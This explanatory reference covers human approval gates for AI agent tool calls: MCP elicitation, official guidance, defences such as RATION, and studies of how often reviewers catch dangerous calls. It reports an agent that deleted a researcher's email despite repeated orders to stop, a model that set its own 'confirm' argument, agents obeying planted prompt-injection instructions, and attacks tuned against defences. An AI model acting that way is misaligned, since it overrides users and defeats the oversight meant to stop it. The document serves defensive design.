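According to an IMDA case study, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run commands or make web requests. A developer can approve a command permanently, for example to fetch a page of documentation. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

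IMDA also advises organisations to deny a call if supervisors are unreachable or if no approval policy covers a new kind of action. By contrast, GitLab by default allows calls to a tool that has no rule.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Their examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They would also hold any request to delete logs, because an attacker might want to erase them.

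The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an overeager or hijacked agent could exempt its own calls. They recommend classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, but leave organisations to decide how to weigh the three. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, which would rule out some of the retailer's tools.

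### When is a review worth its cost?

The following test is this reference's own, not an official standard. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the call is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong call runs.
- d is the share of wrong calls that the reviewer catches.
- c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

If the call runs without review, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews it, the wrong calls they miss still cause an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L, and the review costs c. Review is the cheaper option when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

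p × d × L > c

In this invented example, one call in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of wrong calls, and each review costs $1 (25 cents for the supervisor's time and 75 cents for the delay). Reviewing a $20 refund prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $20, or 1.6 cents, so the refund should run at once. Reviewing a bulk deletion that would cost $50,000 if it were wrong prevents an expected loss of $40, so the deletion should wait for a person.

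With these figures, review pays for itself when the possible loss is above $1,250. The retailer's much lower threshold of $100 for refunds would be justified if more than one in 80 refunds above $100 were wrong, which could well be the case because larger refunds attract more fraud. The retailer can estimate the rate by auditing a sample of past refunds.

An organisation has less data on rare calls such as bulk deletions, but it also needs a less precise estimate of their error rate. Reviewing the $50,000 deletion is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above one in 40,000.

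The test also explains IMDA's checkpoints. High-stakes and irreversible actions have a large L. Atypical behaviour has a large p, because a call the agent doesn't normally make is more likely to be a mistake or an attack. Users can set their own limits because the same loss matters more to some people than to others.

L should include harm to outsiders, such as the person who lost their place in the gym class. The test also treats one loss of $50,000 as equal to 2,500 losses of $20, so a small shop that could not survive the large loss should be more cautious than the test implies.

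### When asking is not enough

A call can pass the test and still be too dangerous to run. If the reviewer catches only 20% of wrong calls, reviewing the $50,000 deletion still prevents an expected loss of $10 for a cost of $1. The review would be worth its cost even if the reviewer caught only slightly more than 2% of wrong deletions, but the rest would still go through.

| How the retailer handles the deletion | Expected loss | Cost of review | Total per deletion |
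|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it at once | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches 80% | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches 20% | $40 | $1 | $41 |
| Keeps the data recoverable, with no review | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |

The last row assumes that restoring the data after a wrong deletion costs $500 in staff time. Even with storage costs, being able to restore the data could be much cheaper than relying on a good reviewer. It also removes the need to ask for approval, because the possible $500 loss is below the $1,250 threshold.

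Some calls can't be made reversible, such as sending the customer list to an outsider. For these, the retailer should compare the remaining risk with the benefit of letting the agent make the call. If the agent saves $15 of staff time on each permanent deletion, the saving exceeds the $11 total with the better reviewer but not the $41 total with the worse one. With the worse reviewer, the retailer should refuse the agent's call and have an employee do the work, if the employee makes fewer mistakes.

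Refusing a call is easiest when the agent has no ordinary use for it. The retailer's agent normally fetches only couriers' tracking pages, so refusing all other web addresses would rarely interfere with its work. Asking a supervisor about them would give an attacker a chance to get one approved.

### Withholding tools until someone authorises them

GitLab's Always Deny mode hides a tool permanently. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead hide risky tools until the agent needs them and has authorisation to use them. Their system needs an entry for each tool that lists what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool's entry also lists facts that a trusted source must establish first, such as "recipient confirmed" for sending an email. The system then works in three steps:

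1. Ordinary code searches for the cheapest chain of tools that would complete the task, with a penalty for risky ones.
2. The agent sees only the next tool or tools in the chain. If a risky tool lacks authorisation, the code hides it and offers a tool that can supply the missing fact, such as a confirmation step.
3. If no trusted tool can supply the fact, the code keeps the risky tool hidden and requests help from a person.

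The retailer could hide issue_refund until the order system had verified the customer's identity and confirmed that the parcel was lost. An agent asked only to find an order would never see the refund tool, so a hidden instruction could not make it issue a refund.

Iyer and Babu tested the idea on a synthetic benchmark with 100 tools. They first used a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the required tool.

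| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The next in the chain, without an authorisation check | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next in the chain, with an authorisation check | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every ordinary task in all three conditions. But when the penalty for risky tools was smaller, the system kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that it then had to block, and half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

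The researchers repeated the last two conditions with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. For every model, the rate of dangerous calls fell from 25% to 0%. These uniform results mostly reflect the benchmark's design. A quarter of the attack tasks offered the dangerous tool too early, and the test forced the models to choose a tool where possible. The rate fell to 0% because an agent can't call a tool that the software has withheld.

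The defence depends on where the authorising facts come from. It failed when Iyer and Babu let planted text set them, so the retailer couldn't trust "parcel lost" if it came from the customer's message or the agent's summary of a web page. The defence also doesn't prevent misuse after authorisation. Once `issue_refund` became visible, the agent could still refund the wrong amount.

A person can also authorise a batch of work in advance. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can access and the most it can transfer. The director makes this one decision instead of approving each salary.

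### A separate policy for each task

The same call can be expected in one task and suspicious in another, so RATION, the access-control system from Du and colleagues, builds a policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts limits such as "send only to this address" or "spend at most $200". It also matches the request to a category of past tasks, which supplies a list of permitted tools and limits on total activity.

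During the task, ordinary code checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool not on the list. Each time the agent reaches an activity limit and has to reconsider, the code raises that limit by half so that it doesn't keep interrupting.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. One of the other defences, Tool Filter, restricts which tools the agent can use. The table shows the results on the two benchmarks with the most open-ended or varied tasks.

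| Benchmark and measure | No defence | RATION | Tool Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap: attacks that succeeded | 38.7% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| DTap: tasks completed when not under attack | 80.7% | 80.4% | 29.0% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 53.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed when not under attack | 68.3% | 63.3% | 0.0% |

On the other two benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks from 62.5% and 46.8% to 0.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. Tool Filter stopped slightly more attacks than RATION on DTap and AgentDyn, but made the agent nearly useless. Any scheme that withholds tools risks the same problem, although Iyer and Babu's system might do better because it updates the visible tools at each step.

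Most of RATION's protection came from limits based on the user's request, which reduced successful attacks on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. The lists and thresholds from past tasks lowered the rate further, to 1.4%. RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a web address that the user had named returned a "not found" error. The agent responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs without RATION, for example by trying addresses nobody had asked for, and in none with it.

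Attackers who know about the defence succeed more often. Du and colleagues used software to refine attacks against RATION on DTap's telecom tasks, and up to 15.7% succeeded, compared with 6.4% of the original attacks. The successful attacks mainly exploited tool descriptions. When the researchers restored trusted descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%, which is another reason for the retailer to supply its own approved wording. The main tests used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, partly because attacks on them succeeded often enough to measure, so newer models may give different rates.

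The retailer couldn't adopt RATION unchanged, because the system assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and a support agent's requests come from strangers. If a fraudster asked for a $500 refund, the model could turn the request into a rule that permits the refund. The retailer would have to take its limits from its own refund policy and verified order records instead. RATION also permits every tool and applies the loosest activity limits when a request matches no category, whereas IMDA would deny an action that no policy covers.

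RATION doesn't normally involve a person, but Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive system could ask the user to confirm calls that violate the policy. At the retailer, those requests should go to a supervisor. A $150 refund that matched a verified lost order could then run immediately, while a $60 refund for an order the courier had recorded as delivered would wait for the supervisor.

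## How does an approval gate work, and do deployed systems have one?

An approval gate has to hold a call, get a decision from someone authorized to make it, and then run exactly the call that person approved. MCP leaves most of this to developers, many of whom have not implemented it. In most of the popular open-source agent software that researchers examined in November 2026, tool calls ran without approval by default.

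### One refund, step by step

Suppose J. Martin writes that a $180 order, a coat and a scarf, never arrived, and the agent emits a call to issue_refund. Two weeks earlier the retailer had refunded the same customer $60. A well-built gate would handle the call like this:

1. Intercept the call. The retailer's application passes the call to the enforcement point instead of the payments company's server. It also adds the request number, which the model never chooses.
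2. Look up the label. The enforcement point finds issue_refund in the registry by server address and name, compares the definition's fingerprint with the approved one, and checks the arguments against the schema. This refund would bring the customer's 30-day total to $240, so the call is high-impact.
3. Apply the strictest matching rule. One rule might allow refunds to verified customers while another requires approval for high-impact calls. In the permission software that Yan built, "never" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". The software also asks a person if no rule matches or the check itself fails.
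4. Save the agent's state. A supervisor may take twenty minutes to answer. The application stores the conversation and the pending call in a database and stops the loop, so the model does not run in the meantime. The enforcement point reserves the $180 against the day's refund limit.
5. Show the request to a supervisor.
6. Check the approver's authority. When an answer arrives, the application verifies that it came from a signed-in employee whose role covers refunds of this size. A "yes" typed into the customer's chat has no effect.
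7. Tie the approval to the exact call. The application computes a fingerprint of the tool's address, its version and all the arguments, and stores it with the approval and an expiry time. Just before running the call, it computes the fingerprint again and refuses the call if the two differ.
8. Run the call once. The application marks the approval as used before it sends the refund, so a second click can't release a second payment. If the connection drops, the application looks up the refund's status by request number before it tries again.
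9. Log the outcome. The record covers the call, its grade, the rule, what the supervisor saw, who answered and what happened. The application then reloads the conversation and gives the model the result.

The facts behind a request can change while it waits for approval, so the enforcement point should repeat its checks after the approval arrives. For example, a colleague might have refunded the same order by phone in the meantime.

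A call's effect can change after approval even if its arguments don't. If a supervisor approves an email with an attachment called invoice.pdf, the agent could replace the file before the email goes out, and the arguments would still match the approved ones, so the fingerprint has to cover the file's contents as well as its name.

### When the supervisor does not approve

If the supervisor rejects the refund, the application returns an error to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool errors can include feedback that helps the model correct the call and try again. Retrying is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but risky after a rejection. If a customer with no earlier refunds asked for $180, the agent could respond to a rejection by trying $90, which is only medium-impact and would run immediately. Once a supervisor has rejected a refund, the retailer should hold every later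 refund on that order. It is also worth telling the model not to retry, but the model might not follow that instruction.

A request that nobody answers should expire, perhaps after 30 minutes, and an approval that arrives later should have no effect. The log should record expired and rejected requests separately, because many rejections suggest the agent is making bad requests, while many expired requests suggest the retailer has too few supervisors on duty.

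Sometimes the call changes while the supervisor is deciding. If J. Martin finds the $30 scarf at a neighbour's house, the agent may make a new call for $150. Approval of the old call would not cover the new one, even though the amount is smaller, so the application should cancel the pending request and show a new one. If the supervisor edits the amount, the application has to tie the approval to the edited call and tell the model the new amount, or the agent may promise the customer the old one.

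An approver can also be unreachable, because no supervisor is on shift or the approval service has crashed. IMDA advises denying calls in that case, so the gate fails closed and J. Martin would have to wait until morning. If the gate failed open instead, it would let through every refund requested during the outage, and an attacker who could crash the approval service could bypass it.

Deployed products differ in what they do when no user is present to approve a call. When Yao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, without a user, it refused to delete a note because nobody could approve the deletion. Crush, another coding agent, shows an approval dialog when a user is present but approves calls automatically when one is not.

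### Why the decision has to come from outside the model

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". That had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to fit within the model's limit. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction, and it then began deleting her email.

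Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept issuing commands to delete more. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and that her post drew nearly 10 million views.

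The explanation about compaction is Yue's own. Whatever the cause, she had given the agent an instruction but had no gate to hold the first deletion. Her orders to stop were also just text for the model, so she needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on the model. The retailer could give supervisors a stop button that makes the enforcement point refuse every call.

Some tool developers try to build confirmation into the tool by adding an argument such as "confirm", which must be true before the tool will act. But the model fills in the tool's arguments, so it can set this one to true itself. Yao and colleagues ran 160 tests in which a model called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to delete a note using such a tool. In 135 of them, the model set "confirm" to true on its first call without consulting the user. The user had asked for the deletion, so the model did no harm, but the argument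 did not add a human decision.

### What the approver should see

A supervisor who sees only the tool's name and a block of code has little to base a decision on. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data, with useful information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. For J. Martin's refund, the request might contain these lines (the details are invented).

| What the supervisor sees | Where the application gets it |
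|---|---|
| Refund $180 to J. Martin, card ending 4417 | The call's arguments and the order system |
| Order 48213: coat $150, scarf $30 | The order system |
| The courier recorded delivery on 1 December | The courier's tracking record |
| Refunds to this customer over 30 days: $240, including this one | The retailer's refund records |
| The agent cannot undo this refund | The registry |
| Reason given by the agent: lost | The model; unverified |

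The third line is the most likely to change the supervisor's mind, because it contradicts the agent's reason. An agent that accepted the customer's claim might have left that line out. The application should therefore assemble the request from its own records instead of letting the model write it. A hijacked agent could describe a theft as a routine refund and supply a high confidence score. Even without an attacker, IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

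Showing the arguments themselves also matters, because a summary such as "Send the customer a reply" would hide an unfamiliar address in the recipient field. The Model Context Protocol advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs before the call goes to the server, so that users can catch accidental or deliberate data leaks.

IMDA also suggests matching the form of the person's response to the decision. A simple approve or reject is enough for access to a database. For a plan with several steps, it may be more productive to let the person edit the plan first. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before a decision. The retailer could reasonably ask for one sentence on each of its four daily exports and six deletions, but requiring one for all 80 high-impact calls would add a lot of typing.

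Computer commands are harder to present, since even a programmer may misread a long one. When Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy proposes a complex command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. In IMDA's example, a one-line command copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder. CodeBuddy explains each step, tells the user to expect a password prompt, and adds that the original database will not change because the operation is read-only.

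That last phrase shows that a correct explanation can still make a command seem safer than it is. The command only reads the database, but it creates a second copy of everything in it, which someone could steal. The retailer's export_customer_list has the same problem. IMDA's case study doesn't report whether CodeBuddy's explanations help its users catch bad commands.

In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval to run a command can be permanent. Users and organisations can set more permissive defaults for a prototype than for a project that has access to passwords or live systems. CodeBuddy also adds a trust check the first time someone uses a newly connected MCP server.

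A permanent approval is a standing rule made by someone who may have looked at only one call. An expiry date limits the damage if that person was wrong. The retailer has no reason to let a refund approval cover more than one call, since each refund has a different customer, amount and reason.

### Elicitation

So far the retailer's own application has run the gate. MCP also gives the server a way to get an answer from a person, called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes the exchange, which for a refund would go as follows:

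1. The host forwards the call to the payments company's server.
2. Instead of paying, the server returns a result that marks the call as needing input, with a message and a short form.
3. The host shows the form to the user and makes clear which server sent it.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's response, and the server pays or refuses.

The response can be "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Cancel" means the user closed the form without choosing, so a server might reasonably ask again later. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) replaced an older design in which the server sent the host its own request. The call now goes to the server twice, so the server should check that the order number and amount are the same both times.

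Elicitation sends the question to "the user", so the retailer would have to redirect it from the customer to a supervisor, as with Copilot Studio's prompts. Servers must tie each question to a user's identity, and a remote server should take that identity from login credentials where possible. If the retailer's application logs in to the payments server with one shared key, the server can't determine which employee answered, or whether an employee answered at all.

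The payments company could use elicitation's other mode, which sends the user to a web page, and require the supervisor to sign in there. This mode is for passwords, payments and other matters that should not pass through the host. In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so a server that paid on receiving "accept" would pay before the supervisor had decided.

Elicitation works only with hosts that support it, and each host declares its support when it sends a call. The specification requires servers to handle a declined, cancelled or failed question. But Yao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host can't relay the question at all.

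### How servers confirm destructive calls

Yao and colleagues studied how both sides behave in practice. On the server side, they sorted the destructive tools in their sample of 1,000 code repositories into five tiers, based on what happens by default when a model calls the tool.

| Tier | Confirmation by the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive annotation | 70% |
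| T1 | None, but the tool has a destructive annotation | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Elicitation where the host supports it; otherwise the tool runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | A person must answer, or the tool refuses | 0.5% |

The bottom two tiers, T0 and T1, together contain an estimated 90% of destructive tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. Much of this estimate depends on 40 repositories that the researchers read closely. In some of these, their automatic search had missed destructive tools. Leaving out any one of those repositories only moves the total to between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is less reliable because it depends more on individual repositories.

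Few servers use elicitation. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it, and in 19 of those, 168 tools use it by default before a destructive action. The researchers read the code of all 168 to see what each does when the host can't relay the question to the user. Thirty proceed anyway, 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can supply, and 38 refuse, so 130 of the 168 can run without a person's approval.

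### How hosts confirm them

The researchers traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 were software kits for building agents.

| What the host does by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompts the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt | 1 |
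| Uses a language model to decide | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

The seven that prompt the user include the code editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the approval prompt with a language model. The 32 with no approval step are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits. A retailer that built its support agent with one of these kits would start without a gate. Seven of the kits have an approval option that is off by default, five others let developers insert their own check before a call, and the remaining four have neither.

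The study also found that annotating a tool as destructive does little by itself. The annotation made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts, because some prompt for approval with or without it and the rest ignore it. On those hosts, a T1 tool is no better protected than a T0 tool.

AI coding agents traced these paths through the hosts' code. An agent from a different company repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts with a dummy server, and the calls ran, stopped or triggered a prompt as expected from the code. When the researchers hid an instruction in text the agent read, telling it to delete an extra note, four of the five inexpensive models tested deleted the note in at least some runs.

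Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) conducted a larger but less detailed study of hosts, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They collected 1,723 applications from GitHub and used a language model to classify their code. They counted an approval step only if it blocked the tool until the user answered. One application they describe, ChatMCP, shows a dialog that the user can close only by choosing to allow or cancel. Another, NextChat, passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it.

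| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets users enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Has a blocking approval step | 37.2% |
| Has neither an approval step nor a list of enabled tools | 20.0% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was a log and a list of enabled tools without an approval step. Users of these applications can decide in advance which tools the agent has, but not which calls it makes. The retailer would have to choose between allowing no refunds and allowing refunds of any size.

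The 37.2% isn't directly comparable with Yao and colleagues' result, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in an application's code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether a new installation would use one. For example, Majeed and colleagues describe the desktop application 5ire as asking for confirmation before each tool call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The option may be off by default, or the two teams may have read different versions. Majeed and colleagues' classifier also received at most 20 files of code on human oversight per application, so it could have missed some approval steps. Its answers across all the study's questions were 96.5% accurate on 30 applications that the researchers checked by hand.

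### Why neither side asks

Either the host or the server can request human approval for a destructive call. To measure how often neither does, Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each host. For the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval by default. The host prompted the user in 31.9% of pairs, while the server obtained a person's response in only about 3%.

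These percentages count pairs of tools and applications, not calls or users, so an obscure chat program counts as much as VS Code. Some users will also have turned approval on or off. The unapproved share depends heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered it to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation for these. Using all 41 open-source hosts, including the kits, raised it to 74.9%.

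Server developers and host developers often expect each other to ask the user for approval. One server, which controls mapping software, skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. Developers of kits for building agents leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kit. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting an entire database asks for confirmation through elicitation, but proceeds if the host doesn't support it. The tool would delete the database without asking anyone if it were connected to the chat application LibreChat or to OpenAI's agent kit, because by default neither host relays the server's question or prompts the user itself.

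The server can't correct for this because it can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user. If the server also prompts, a careful user may have to approve the same deletion twice, but if it doesn't, there may be no approval at all. Yao and colleagues cite Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a component that can't obtain confirmation would refuse.

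### What would close the gap

The researchers calculated what would happen under three changes. The table gives the results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the automatic search wrongly flagged as destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs where the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
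| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless an annotation marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would barely help, because so few tools use it. Prompting by default would help far more. The remaining 5.4%, a low estimate, comes from tools wrongly annotated as safe. Hosts could catch some of these, such as refund tools marked as non-destructive, by prompting for every tool not marked read-only, but users would then see more prompts.

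Even without that addition, prompting by default would more than double the share of these harmless pairs that trigger a prompt. People who see many needless prompts may stop reading them.

If servers refused whenever they could not get an answer, no destructive call would run unapproved, but most would not run at all, because most hosts can't show the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host's own prompt and the server would then refuse it because it had no record of the approval. Yao and colleagues propose letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked, though it would still have to trust that declaration.

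For now, they advise application developers to configure approval themselves. The retailer can then test its gate as the researchers did, with a dummy server that records every call it receives but pays no refunds. A request for a $180 refund should not appear in the server's log until a supervisor approves it. A rejected or expired request should never appear there, and clicking "approve" twice should produce only one entry.

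## Do people catch dangerous calls when they are asked?

People often miss dangerous calls even when asked to approve them. When Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into ordinary coding sessions, about six in seven testers approved it. People catch more when they expect threats and when the approval prompt explains what a call would do. But most of the evidence comes from volunteers and paid testers, whereas the retailer's supervisors would be employees responsible for the system at stake.

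### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

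Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The decline is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The 17% and the 5% therefore come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was announcing an automated check that would replace most prompts and had blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees with Anthropic that confirmation fatigue is real.

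A supervisor at the retailer has more at stake than these testers, who had no code of their own at risk, because the supervisor might have to explain a missing customer record. The supervisor also knows what a normal refund looks like, and reviews requests as a job rather than as an interruption to other work. But the supervisor does this for months instead of one session, and a fraudulent refund is harder to tell from a genuine one than a clearly dangerous command is from a safe one. The retailer's figure could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

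It does show that the retailer can't assume a good catch rate. A review pays for itself above a threshold of $1,250 if the reviewer catches 80% of wrong calls, as we assumed earlier. That threshold rises to about $7,350 if the reviewer catches 13.6%, and to $20,000 if the reviewer catches 5%.

### Expecting a threat

People do better when they know that threats are coming. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were dangerous. Although the game warned players about threats, the average player missed one in three across 409,000 decisions. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

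The game was informal and its players chose to take part, so the gap between its results and Anthropic's could have several causes. One likely cause is how rare the threats were. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Reading a refund request isn't much like searching an X-ray image, but a supervisor who sees one wrong call in 1,000 has even less reason to expect one than those screeners had to expect a target.

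### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking reflexively. They may be, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls if one in 1,000 were wrong.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. But a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether people catch dangerous plans.

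Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

If people tire of prompts, they might do better by deciding once, in advance. Yan compared these two approaches, prompts and advance decisions, in August 2026. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards.

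The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, they decided on all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
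- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
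| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants let most of the required actions through under all three designs. After adjustment for the action and its order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with per-action approval could have been due to chance.

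Standing rules did badly because most left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 (66.8%).

People with per-action approval let through only 40.3% of the same seven actions. If the standing-rules group had approved the returned actions at that rate, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as per-action approval. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from how people answered the prompts, rather than from bad "allow" rules.

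Yan's data don't show why they approved so many. Some wary people had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompts, which raised the approval rate among those who did. But that can't be the main reason, because 60.4% of this group's overreaching actions ran, even counting those that were blocked automatically. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, even though one protected them less.

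Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", because they could not have known what the agent would attempt. The retailer, by contrast, can list the data that a support agent needs and forbid access to the rest.

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to even out the group sizes. Among the 94 people randomised at first, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits did not create the gap. But only 16 of the 94 had standing rules, and the confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points.

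The study lasted about 11 minutes and used no real money or data. Its participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but 7 of the 18 actions they were asked about were overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain language.

### Prompts that show commands but not effects

Even a careful user can approve a harmful call if the prompt leaves out important details. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (a few involved both).

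Such reports rarely mention the approval prompts that worked, so their numbers don't measure how often review fails. They do suggest that much of the harm from approval fatigue comes from people switching the gate off. Zhong and colleagues point out that leaving it on may mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

The 31 uninformative prompts showed commands rather than their effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in that script. The threat players missed most often in scalex.dev's game was a similar command, "npm run analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address.

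The retailer's supervisors would face the same problem with email attachments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds "report.csv" from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

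To find out what helps, the researchers split 80 volunteers evenly among four prompts and had each person make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
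| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from 20 points better than the log to 4 points worse. Neither of the fuller prompts worked especially well when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In both groups, people approved 7 of 30 such requests.

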